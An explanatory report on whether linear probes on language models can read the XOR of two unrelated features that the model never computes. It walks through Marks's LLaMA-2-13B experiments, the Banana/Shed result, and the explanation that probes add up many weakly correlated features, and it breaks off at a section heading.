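# Whether linear probes recover features a model never computes, by combining correlated features

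## What a linear probe can read, and why XOR is a hard case

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether they encode some property of the input, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Probes are a standard tool for studying language models because they take little compute and require only the network and a set of labelled examples. It is less clear what a successful probe shows about the network. This problem became acute in 2024, when probes on a language model classified almost perfectly the exclusive or (XOR) of two unrelated properties of a sentence. XOR is true when exactly one of the two properties is true, and the model had no evident reason to compute it. Models may compute such combinations anyway, or the probe may construct them from other things that the model computes for other reasons.

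### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream, which carries these activations through the layers, as a running sum in which each component of a layer reads the current activation and adds its output to it. What an early layer adds therefore tends to persist, even if no later layer needs it.

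Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains the word *not*" or "is about football". Barez and colleagues use the word only for a structure in the activations that causally affects the model's behaviour. Using that definition for XOR would assume an answer to the question in dispute. A basic feature is one whose definition does not refer to the other features under discussion.

Much research assumes that models store features as directions, so that switching a feature on moves the activation by roughly the same step whatever else the sentence contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases that fit this picture and several that do not, such as some models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. It concludes that the claim can only be tested for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Any probing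 result likewise applies only to the model, layer, feature and dataset tested.

A linear probe exploits such directions. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > t

Training the probe finds the weights and threshold that best fit the labelled examples, while the model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers for this reason. They also noted that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

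Suppose that activations have only two coordinates and that the feature is "contains *not*". A probe sees four training sentences and then five new ones:

| Sentence | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Contains "not" | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Training 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Training 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | no | no |
| Training 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | no | no |
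| New 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| New 2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 | yes | yes |
| New 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| New 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | no | no |
| New 5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | no | no |

No threshold on x₁ alone separates the training sentences, since one with "not" has x₁ = 0.4 and one without it has x₁ = 0.6. x₂ alone doesn't separate them either, because it takes the same two values in both groups. But weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0.5 classify all four correctly. On the new sentences, the probe gets four of five right, a score of 80%.

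The useless coordinate got as much weight as the useful one because subtracting it cancels noise that the two share. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes the same point about recordings of brain activity. This matters for XOR because a probe can combine any coordinates in a weighted sum, and high accuracy does not show how many it used.

A probe should be judged only by its score on new examples, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a small training set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that to show a decoder distinguishes cats from dogs in general, one has to test it on cats and dogs that weren't in the training set. Two particular photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, evoke different patterns even in the retina, so a decoder trained on retinal signals would tell those two apart.

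The test needs a linear probe because a more flexible one could compute the XOR of two features itself, so its success would not show that the model had computed it. Flexible probes can also fit labels that have no basis in the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a small neural network as a probe on a task about the colours of objects. Across six models, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time. The same network trained on shuffled labels reached 88 to 99%.

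### Two features on a square

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Two features a and b then have four combinations, which form the corners of a square:

| | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **b = 1** | AND no, OR yes, XOR yes | AND yes, OR yes, XOR no |
| **b = 0** | AND no, OR no, XOR no | AND no, OR yes, XOR yes |

A linear probe on this square is a straight line with "yes" on one side. The line a + b = 1.5 cuts off the top right corner, which gives AND. The line a + b = 0.5 separates the bottom left corner from the other three, which gives OR. If a model stores a and b as directions, a linear probe can therefore read both AND and OR without the model computing either.

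XOR is different, because its two "yes" corners face each other across a diagonal. Suppose that some weights and threshold did work, so that w₁a + w₂b > t exactly when XOR is true. The four corners then require:

- from (1,0): w₁ > t
- from (0,1): w₂ > t
- from (0,0): 0 ≤ t
- from (1,1): w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Combining this with the last inequality gives 2t < t, so t is negative. This contradicts the third inequality, so no such line exists.

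Adding more coordinates does not let a linear probe read XOR if each feature shifts the activation by a fixed vector, regardless of the other feature. In that case, the activations at (1,0) and (0,1) have the same sum as those at (0,0) and (1,1). The same equality holds for any weighted sum of the coordinates, so a linear probe cannot put the first two activations above a threshold and the other two below it.

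XOR means "a or b, but not both", but a linear probe cannot read it by subtracting AND from OR, even though it can read each of those separately. Both probes read the same sum, a + b, and differ only in their thresholds, which are part of the probes, not the activations. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves zero. The model must first perform some nonlinear step, such as computing and storing a value for AND. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out in 1969 which functions particular neural architectures could not represent, and XOR became the stock example.

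Trained models don't always make XOR readable, so the 2024 result was not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but at the fourth of seven layers they were 99% accurate at telling whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues take this as a lesson in choosing the right feature. It is also an example of XOR, since a stone is black if exactly one of two things is true, and white otherwise: the stone belongs to the player about to move, or White is about to move.

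#### The three-quarters baseline

If the four corners are equally common, a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on XOR with no information about it beyond what a and b already supply. The OR probe does so because its answers match XOR at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and differ only at (1,1). No line does better, because none gets all four corners right, and noise cannot raise accuracy above 75% as long as it has the same distribution at every corner.

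An XOR probe therefore has to beat 75%, rather than the 50% of a coin toss, when the four combinations of the two features are equally common. The baseline changes when they are not, because a line can classify every combination correctly except the rarest. If only 4% of the sentences have both features, for example, the OR probe scores 96% on XOR. An XOR accuracy is hard to interpret without the frequencies of the four combinations.

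### The product of two features

The square shows that something is missing from a and b, and a change of notation shows what. Write +1 for true and −1 for false. Any function of the two features, whatever its values at the four corners, then has the form

f(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

with exactly one choice of the four coefficients. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove this for any number of features. For two it is a matter of four equations in four unknowns, and each coefficient is an average over the corners. The last one is

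c₃ = ¼ [f(+1,+1) + f(−1,−1) − f(+1,−1) − f(−1,+1)]

which is the sum along one diagonal minus the sum along the other. The familiar functions come out as follows:

- OR = ½ + ½a + ½b − ½ab
- AND = −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab
- XOR = −ab

The first is also the opening example of O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, which presents it as the maximum of two bits. The ab term is the interaction, the part of a function that no weighted sum of a and b can express. OR and AND also have a and b terms, and a threshold on those is enough to compute them, but XOR has only the ab term. When the four combinations of a and b are equally common, ab is uncorrelated with both a and b, so knowing either feature alone doesn't help predict it.

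The same expansion applies to activations, one coordinate at a time. Average the activations of all sentences at each corner, and the four averages have the form

h(a, b) = h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·w

where u, v and w are lists of numbers as long as the activation. If w is zero, the four averages lie flat, as a parallelogram, and XOR is out of reach. If w points out of the plane of u and v, two opposite corners rise above that plane and the other two sink below it, and a probe can slip a flat cut between the pairs. How well it then does depends on the size of w compared with the noise.

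A probe that separates XOR without error has a higher average weighted sum at the two "yes" corners than at the two "no" corners. If w were zero, those averages would be equal, so an accurate XOR probe proves that the activations contain some ab component. A part of the model may exist to produce that component. The component may also come from other features that happen to vary a little with ab, or from any nonlinear step that treats a slightly differently when b is present.

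### Decodable, computed, used

A probe tests whether a property is *decodable*, meaning that the probe can read it from the activations. It does not test whether the property is *computed*, meaning that some part of the model has the function of producing it, or *used*, meaning that later computation depends on it.

A probe can decode a property that the model does not compute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every example in a model's training data had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it. Even an untrained network can make a property easier to decode. Alain and Bengio put probes on a digit-recognition network before training it, and its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first nonlinear step. A property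 has an incidental representation if it is decodable as a side effect like this, though nothing in training favoured producing it.

In this report, a model "never computes explicitly" the XOR of two features if no part of it has the function of producing that XOR, even if a probe reads it perfectly. Neuroscientists sometimes use "explicit" differently. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, they call information explicit when a downstream neuron could read it out directly. In that sense, any XOR that a linear probe can read is explicit by definition.

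A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports ten combinations of model and task in which researchers could steer the model's behaviour through its activations although the standard linear readouts failed. A nonlinear probe recovered five of them, and every decoder tried failed on the other five. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) argues that linear readability is only a proxy for what later layers can use, because most steps from layer to layer are nonlinear. A layer that needed the XOR of a and b could compute it from the two features, which makes it even stranger to find XORs already in the activations with no apparent purpose.

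Finally, a probe can succeed on a feature that the model lacks. Suppose that every sentence with "not" in a dataset has more than ten words and every other sentence has fewer. A probe on a model that tracked only length could then detect "not" perfectly, even on held-out sentences from the same dataset. Only sentences without this correlation, such as short ones with "not", would expose the mistake. An XOR probe can make the same mistake even when a and b are balanced, because the correlated feature only has to match a XOR b. The probe can also combine hundreds of weakly correlated features instead of relying on one.

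## The experiments that found XOR in a language model

The XOR result came out of an argument about probes trained without labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) tested methods for finding a language model's knowledge when nobody can supply the right answers. Rohin Shah, a co-author at Google DeepMind, pointed out in an online discussion of the paper that one of its results made sense only if the model's activations contained the XOR of two unrelated features. Sam Marks, another researcher, found this so implausible that he ran experiments to disprove it, but *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) reported that Shah was right.

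### Banana and shed

The main method that Farquhar and colleagues examined, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of texts. For a film review, one text ends by calling the review positive and the other ends by calling it negative. Exactly one of the two is right, so a probe for truth should give them opposite answers. The method trains a linear probe to do that, without telling it which answer is correct. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two texts, training minimises

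[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

added up over all pairs. The first term penalises answers that aren't opposite, and the second penalises answers close to 50%.

A probe could satisfy both terms just by detecting whether the text ends in "positive" or "negative". To prevent this, the method first normalises the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately. It subtracts each group's average activation from every activation in that group, then rescales the group.

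Farquhar and colleagues then added a distracting word to the end of each pair, "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the others. They took activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. Of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number separated Banana from Shed perfectly.

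These probes had learned the XOR of the label and the extra word, rather than just detecting "Banana". Training penalises a probe for giving the same answer to both texts of a pair, as it would if it answered yes to every text with "Banana". To track the extra word and still give opposite answers, a probe has to output yes for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and no for the other two combinations (or the reverse).

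The expansion of the average activations, h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·w, shows why this needs an interaction. Let a be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let b be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. Within each group b averages to zero, so subtracting the group's average removes h₀ + a·u and leaves:

- "positive" texts: b(v + w)
- "negative" texts: b(v − w)

If w were zero, the two texts of a pair would have the same average activation, and a linear probe could not reliably give them opposite answers. The rescaling could itself create a difference, but only if the two groups vary by different amounts.

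### What Shah claimed and what Marks tested

Marks at first thought that the normalisation should have made the result impossible, because it removes what a linear probe could read about the label. Shah replied that it removes the label but leaves the XOR of the label and the extra word. He suggested that a model might store XORs because a weighted sum of a, b and their XOR can produce any true-or-false function of the two features. His evidence that models store XORs was some activation plots that were not in the paper, and he could not remember whether they came from the Banana and Shed data or from a similar experiment.

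Shah guessed that XORs would turn up in other natural contexts too, but called this speculation. Marks tested a much stronger claim, which he acknowledged Shah had not made. He named it "representation of arbitrary XORs". Under this claim, whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if it has no reason to use it. Marks deliberately used "linearly represents" in a weak sense, to mean only that an accurate linear probe exists, so the claim leaves open whether the model computes or uses the XORs.

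Even in this weak sense, the claim would be surprising. If it holds for every pair of features, it also holds for XORs of XORs, so a model with features a, b and c would make a XOR b XOR c readable as well. In general, n features have 2ⁿ − n − 1 XORs of two or more features:

| Features | XORs of exactly two | XORs of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 |

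Marks saw two ways to avoid concluding that models use capacity for all of these. The XORs might be side effects that take no extra capacity, as AND and OR are. Or models might make XORs of pairs readable but not XORs of larger groups, though something would then have to stop the model from combining the pairs. He also thought readable XORs should make probes fail on data unlike their training data, but in practice probes often work on such data.

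A commenter on Marks's post later proved that the claim cannot hold for arbitrarily many features. For linear probes to read every XOR of n features without error, the activations need at least roughly 2^(n/2) coordinates, by a theorem of Forster's about matrices of plus and minus signs. Activations in LLaMA-2-13B, the model Marks tested, have 5,120 coordinates, so the literal claim is false for any 25 features that can occur in every combination. The proof does not rule out XORs of pairs, which are all that Marks's experiments looked for.

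### Alice, Bob and the cities

Marks distrusted the film-review data, partly because he doubted that small models understood such complicated prompts. He used two datasets from his own earlier work on how models represent truth. One has 1,496 statements that a city is in a certain country, some true and some false, and the other has the same statements with "not" added. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, always giving a statement and its negation the same name. This gave him three features:

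- *has_alice*: the text starts with "Alice:"
- *has_not*: the text contains "not"
- *label*: the statement is true

His examples cover all eight combinations, and the last two columns of this table add two of the XORs:

| Text | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice XOR has_not | has_not XOR label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
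| Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy. | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bob: The city of Kaifeng is in Mexico. | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
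| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

*has_not XOR label* is true exactly when the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence is negated. A model that knows geography has an obvious reason to compute this, so finding it would not be surprising. *has_alice XOR has_not* is the important test because it has no such meaning, and Marks stressed that he could see no use for it. The four combinations of these two features are equally common, so the three-quarters baseline applies.

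Marks took the activations at the final token of each sentence from layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. That token is always a full stop, so any information the probes found there about "Alice" or "not" had to come from earlier in the sentence. He trained the probes with logistic regression on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

The probe for *has_alice XOR has_not* succeeded. Marks described his XOR probes as perfectly or almost perfectly accurate in every case he looked at. This accuracy is far above 75%, so for this model, layer and dataset, the ab component is large enough relative to the noise for a probe to use it.

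In a second run, Marks subtracted the average representation of the negated statements from each negated statement's representation, and did the same for the unnegated ones. He had expected this step to rule out the Banana and Shed result. Linear probes could then no longer read *has_not*, but they could still read *has_alice XOR has_not* and *has_not XOR label* with good accuracy.

The centred run is also a stricter test, because it lowers the baseline from 75% to 50%. If each feature only shifted the activation by a fixed vector, centring would remove all information about *has_not*. The probe could then use only *has_alice*, which is uncorrelated with the XOR. The probe's success must therefore come from the interaction.

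Marks also varied the texts. In one version he put "Alice" or "Bob" at the end of the statement and read the activation at that name. In another he replaced the cities with random text written by a LLaMA model, followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", so the features were *has_true* and *has_banana*. The XOR probes still succeeded. This version is closer to the experiment that started the dispute, and arguably a better test of the arbitrary-XOR claim. The word "not" changes the meaning of everything else in a sentence, so a model might have some use for combining it with other features. It is much harder to think of a use for computing whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" appears after random text.

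Linear probes did not succeed on a network with shuffled weights, where the probe for *has_alice XOR has_not* did not exceed 75% accuracy. The ability of probes to read XOR from LLaMA-2-13B therefore seems to depend on something the model learned.

### The small dataset and its split

The city data contain 2,992 statements, of which about 2,400 were used for training. That is fewer than the 5,120 coordinates of each activation, so only the score on the remaining 600 or so statements is informative. Those are enough to distinguish near-perfect accuracy from the baseline. If the test statements were independent, a probe with a true accuracy of 75% would score between about 71% and 79% in 95 out of 100 such tests.

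However, the test statements were not independent of the training statements. Readers of the post noticed that some probes on the shuffled-weights network scored below 50%. That should not happen systematically, because a probe that has learned nothing can still be right half the time by always giving the more common answer.

Marks traced the problem to how he had split the data into training and test sets. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the eight chosen for training include all five true ones. A probe without access to the truth could then learn that statements about India tend to be true. It would get both test statements wrong, because the two left over are false. Since the whole dataset is balanced, any accidental imbalance in the training set produces the opposite imbalance in the test set.

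This flaw makes low scores hard to interpret, but it probably did not produce the high ones. It lowers accuracy in the India example and should do the same for *has_alice XOR has_not*, because a statement and its negation begin with the same name and so have opposite values of this XOR. A probe that memorised the city from one of them would tend to misclassify the other.

One reader suggested drawing both parts of the data at random with replacement, which would remove the dependence but cause some overlap between training and test data. Marks instead ran a larger experiment, with 10,000 inputs, on both LLaMA-2-13B and the shuffled-weights network. Each input consisted of random text from a LLaMA model, followed by either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed".

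Marks treated this rerun mostly as a check that scores far below 50% would not appear with more data. It is weaker evidence about XOR because a probe did badly on *has_true* itself, and the arbitrary-XOR claim does not cover XORs of features that are hard to read. Marks was surprised by how badly the probe did and attributed this to reading the activation one token after "true" or "false". He thought a proper follow-up would need features that a probe can clearly read but that do not depend on a single token.

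### Other models and other data

One commenter ran a similar experiment on a different, unnamed model, using 100,000 Amazon product reviews with Alice or Bob in front. The two features were the name and whether the review was positive. Linear probes were over 90% accurate on each feature. Their accuracy on the XOR of the two varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The commenter described the result as preliminary and had low confidence in it.

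This is clearly below the near-perfect accuracy that Marks found, but it doesn't quite show that the interaction was absent. A probe with no interaction signal reaches 75% only if it can read both features perfectly. If it reads the name perfectly but sentiment with only 90% accuracy, it can reach 90% on the XOR for one of the two names but no more than 50% for the other, an average of 70%. A score of 75% could therefore include a weak interaction, depending on how far the sentiment probe's accuracy was above 90%.

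The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. Marks offered to try the Amazon data on LLaMA-2-13B, which would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data. Another reader suspected that Marks's result depended on the texts being short, simple and uniform. City statements have nearly the same form, so little else varies in the activations, whereas product reviews differ in length, subject and style. That variation could hide a small interaction even if the model processed both datasets the same way.

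A third commenter predicted that XORs would be readable mainly for features with high signal strength. This would limit the number of readable XORs, and it would be consistent with Marks's results if a statement's truth is one of the strongest features in his data. Marks doubted that truth would be among the top 50, though he did not object to a somewhat larger cutoff.

Evidence from a much smaller model is also mostly negative. Pythia is a family of language models released with copies saved throughout training, so researchers can see when a property appears. One group reported that on the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70m, XOR probes beat the 75% baseline only at the last layer and training step 16,000. If the group tried many layers and training steps, one score above the baseline could easily be luck. Even if the result was real, the XOR was not readable at most layers or for most of training.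 *geometry of truth*, an extension of Marks's code, added support for following XORs through Pythia's training, but its documentation reports no results.

There appears to be no published replication on a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation for Marks's observation, but bases it on a small artificial network and does not repeat his test on a language model. The near-perfect scores therefore still come from one researcher and essentially one model.

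This evidence supports Shah's modest claim that XORs can be readable in some cases where nobody would expect the model to need them. It is far from enough to establish the arbitrary-XOR claim, which covers every pair of readable features. Marks tried only a handful of pairs, most involving a conspicuous word such as "Alice" or "banana", and the one reported attempt with product reviews did not reproduce his accuracy.

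## The view that the probe adds up many correlated features

Marks considered several explanations for his results and favored one in which the model never computes the XOR. On this view, the model computes many other features because they help it predict text. Some of these features happen to vary slightly with the product of a and b, and the probe adds up the small variations until they separate "yes" from "no". This fits the shuffled-weights result, because shuffling destroys the features the model has learned and should also destroy any XOR assembled from them.

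### One feature that equals AND

The simplest case needs only one extra feature. Let a be "the first name is Michael" and b be "the last name is Jordan", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A language model has a good reason to compute whether both are true, since text about Michael Jordan differs from text about other Michaels and other Jordans. A single artificial neuron can do this with a ReLU, a common nonlinear step that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

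AND = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The sum in brackets is 1 when both features are true and 0 or −1 otherwise. If the model stores the result along a direction of its own, XOR becomes a weighted sum of three stored features:

XOR = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

The model has done the nonlinear step, so the probe only has to add. Marks gave the AND feature an adjustable weight α, which makes the probe's sum a + b − α·AND:

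| Name | a | b | Probe's sum | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Michael only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Jordan only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 − α | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | no |

A threshold can separate the "yes" rows from the "no" rows only if the last sum is below 1, which requires α > 1. With α = 1, the probe computes OR. With α = 2, it reproduces XOR exactly, and the gap between "yes" and "no" is as wide as it can be for the size of the weights. These values apply when the model stores all three features equally strongly. If it stored AND at half strength, α would have to exceed 2.

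Real models seem to be more complicated than this one neuron. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how a language model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. For the neurons that feed the retrieval of the sport, they measured how much of each neuron's AND-like response came from its own nonlinear step. The median was about 23%, so earlier layers had usually produced much of the response. This makes no difference to a probe, which can use the result wherever it was computed, as long as it is in the activation.

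The extra feature doesn't have to equal AND, or have anything to do with names. The team at Google DeepMind point out that a model should know that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball without concluding that Michael Duncan does. Suppose a dataset contains only those three names and Tim Jordan, and the model stores "plays basketball" as a direction. In this dataset, that feature is true when the name contains both "Michael" and "Jordan" or neither, so it is the opposite of the XOR. A probe could then score 100% on the XOR by reading the basketball direction and reversing the answer. It would misclassify Babe Ruth, who has neither name and played baseball.

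### Many features that vary a little with the product

A model has no obvious reason to combine *has_alice* and *has_not* into one feature like "is Michael Jordan", so Marks suggested that many features each correlate weakly with the AND of the two. The usual worry about probes is that they learn a single feature that correlates with the target. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for example, discusses probes for truth that failed on negated statements and had probably learned one other feature that correlated with truth. When a probe assembles XOR from many features, there might be no such single feature, because none would predict the answer well on its own.

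Correlation with AND is not enough for a feature to help. Consider features that are either on or off, and compare how often each one is on, or "fires", in the four cells. The last column gives the interaction coefficient, which is c₃ from the earlier expansion, calculated from these rates:

| What the feature leans towards | Both | Only a | Only b | Neither | Interaction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
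| a and b separately | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| AND | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | +0.025 |
| OR | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% | −0.025 |
| NOR (neither is true) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | +0.025 |

The feature in the top row fires most often when both a and b are true, so it is correlated with AND. If the cells are equally common, the correlation is about 0.13, higher than the 0.10 for the feature that leans towards AND. But a and b each add ten percentage points to the top-row feature's firing rate, whether or not the other is true, so it gives a probe no information about XOR beyond what a and b already provide.

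The feature that leans towards AND is less correlated with it but more useful. With a and b coded as +1 and −1, its firing rate is

0.225 + 0.025a + 0.025b + 0.025ab

The probe can read a and b from elsewhere in the activation, so it can subtract 0.025a and 0.025b, leaving 0.225 + 0.025ab. This averages 0.25 when the XOR is false and 0.20 when it is true. A difference of five percentage points is almost useless for classifying a single sentence. But if the probe adds up many such features, their ab terms accumulate while their noise partly averages out, though the number of features it needs depends on the noise.

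Features can also cancel each other's unwanted parts. Adding the feature that leans towards AND to the one that leans towards NOR gives average totals of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 across the four cells, which equals 0.45 + 0.05ab. The a and b terms cancel without the probe reading a or b separately.

The sign of the interaction doesn't matter, because the probe can give a feature a positive or negative weight. Features that lean towards OR are therefore as useful as ones that lean towards AND. Ten of the 16 true-or-false functions of two features have an interaction. The other six are "always true", "always false", a, b and the negations of a and b. One commenter on Marks's post made essentially this point, saying that XOR becomes readable if the model stores any function of a and b that isn't a weighted sum of them.

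The team at Google DeepMind used a measure they call the non-linear excess. It is four times the interaction coefficient, so it equals 1 for a feature that matches AND exactly, −1 for OR and 0 for anything linear. The useful features in the table score only 0.1 or −0.1 on this scale.

### What the features might be for "Alice" and "not"

In most datasets, features can become correlated by accident of which examples were chosen. Marks gives an example from his own city data. China has disproportionately many large cities, so a probe trained on a carelessly built dataset might use "contains the word China" as a sign that a statement is true. The design of the Alice and Bob experiment largely rules out such accidents for *has_alice XOR has_not*. Each statement and its negation have the same name in front, so the same cities follow "Alice:" in the negated statements as in the others, and the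 same is true for "Bob:". A feature that responds only to the city therefore cannot correlate with the XOR.

The features that supply the XOR must therefore respond to the name and to "not" in combination. Marks does not suggest any, so the examples here are conjecture. His probes read the activation at the final full stop, where the model predicts what comes next. A line that starts with "Alice:" looks like part of a dialogue, so the model might compute something like "Bob is about to object". This feature would be active mainly when Alice has just spoken, and perhaps more often when she has just denied something. A feature for a woman contradicting someone would have a similar pattern, as would a feature for text from Lewis Carroll's Alice books, where characters often contradict each other.

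It is harder to think of candidate features for the version with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". A feature for "this text has stopped making sense" might respond more strongly to some of the four endings than to others, but there is no particular reason to expect it to correlate with the product. XOR was readable there too, which makes an explanation that relies on meaningful features less plausible.

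### Evidence that probes use correlated features

Experiments on other properties show that probes rely on correlated features even when they don't need to. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) assume that some coordinates of the activation respond only to the property of interest and are enough to classify every training example correctly. They prove that the probe may still give some weight to other coordinates, which belong to a different task.

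The reason is that many probes maximise the margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose that the first of two coordinates is the property's own and the second belongs to another task:

- "yes" examples: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- "no" examples: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The first coordinate alone classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly and increases the margin to about 1.41. A maximum-margin probe therefore uses both, even though the second coordinate has the right sign for only two of the examples. The proof requires the second coordinate to match the label only for the examples nearest the clean boundary, which here are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The probe misclassifies a new "yes" example at (0.5, −1), which the first coordinate alone would classify correctly.

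This probably applies to Marks's probes too. He used logistic regression, and Kumar and colleagues note that this method approaches the maximum-margin solution if a boundary can separate the training examples and training runs long enough. His main dataset had fewer training examples than coordinates, so such a boundary almost certainly existed.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how this affects a method that removes a property from a model's activations by repeatedly training a probe for the property and deleting the direction the probe finds. In one test, the main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They started with a classifier trained not to use negation, so removing negation should not have harmed it. But its accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between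 contradiction and negation except zero. The probes had evidently used features of the main task, and the method deleted those too.

On an artificial dataset where the task was to spot number words and the property was sentence length, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance even when the two were uncorrelated. Deleting enough directions destroys all the information in a representation, so the fall to chance alone is weak evidence about the probes. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger, which is stronger evidence.

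A later experiment on images shows how well a probe can detect an object from correlated features when its training pictures never include that object. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary probes on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, for 148 kinds of object. They then collected pictures that a probe had wrongly classified as containing, for example, a horse, and trained a second probe to tell these from other pictures without horses. At detecting the real objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

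The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.62, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features. They may overstate this somewhat, since a picture that the network mistakes for a horse may have some of a horse's visible features, such as four legs and a mane.

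In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, here of 16,384. They ranked these directions by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how much they influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 of the 100 directions most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 most influential.

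Tiwari and colleagues then deleted groups of directions. Deleting directions near the top of both rankings changed 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting directions that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. A truth probe can therefore read many directions that barely affect the answer. This doesn't prove that those directions merely correlate with truth, since a model could represent truth in places it doesn't use for this task. Part of the mismatch also arises because the ranking doesn't account for how active each direction is. When they took activity into account, deleting the directions they selected for the probe changed 17.6% of the answers.

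Probes for common concepts may depend on fewer features than the aggregation view requires for XOR. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features raise a probe's score in two small language models. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 but never changed the model's next word. However, the probe was most accurate in the layers where a few strong features dominated. This pattern was weaker for truthfulness, whose probe drew on more widely spread features. An assembled XOR probe should draw on features that are even more widely spread, with none dominant.

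None of these experiments tested an XOR. They show that training a probe favours any direction that helps the probe, whatever the model uses that direction for, and the aggregation view needs this to be true. The view also needs LLaMA-2-13B to contain enough features that vary with the product of *has_alice* and *has_not*, which the experiments don't show. In most of the experiments, the correlation came from the examples, whereas in the Alice data it has to come from how the model responds to the two words.

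### Why would features track two unrelated properties?

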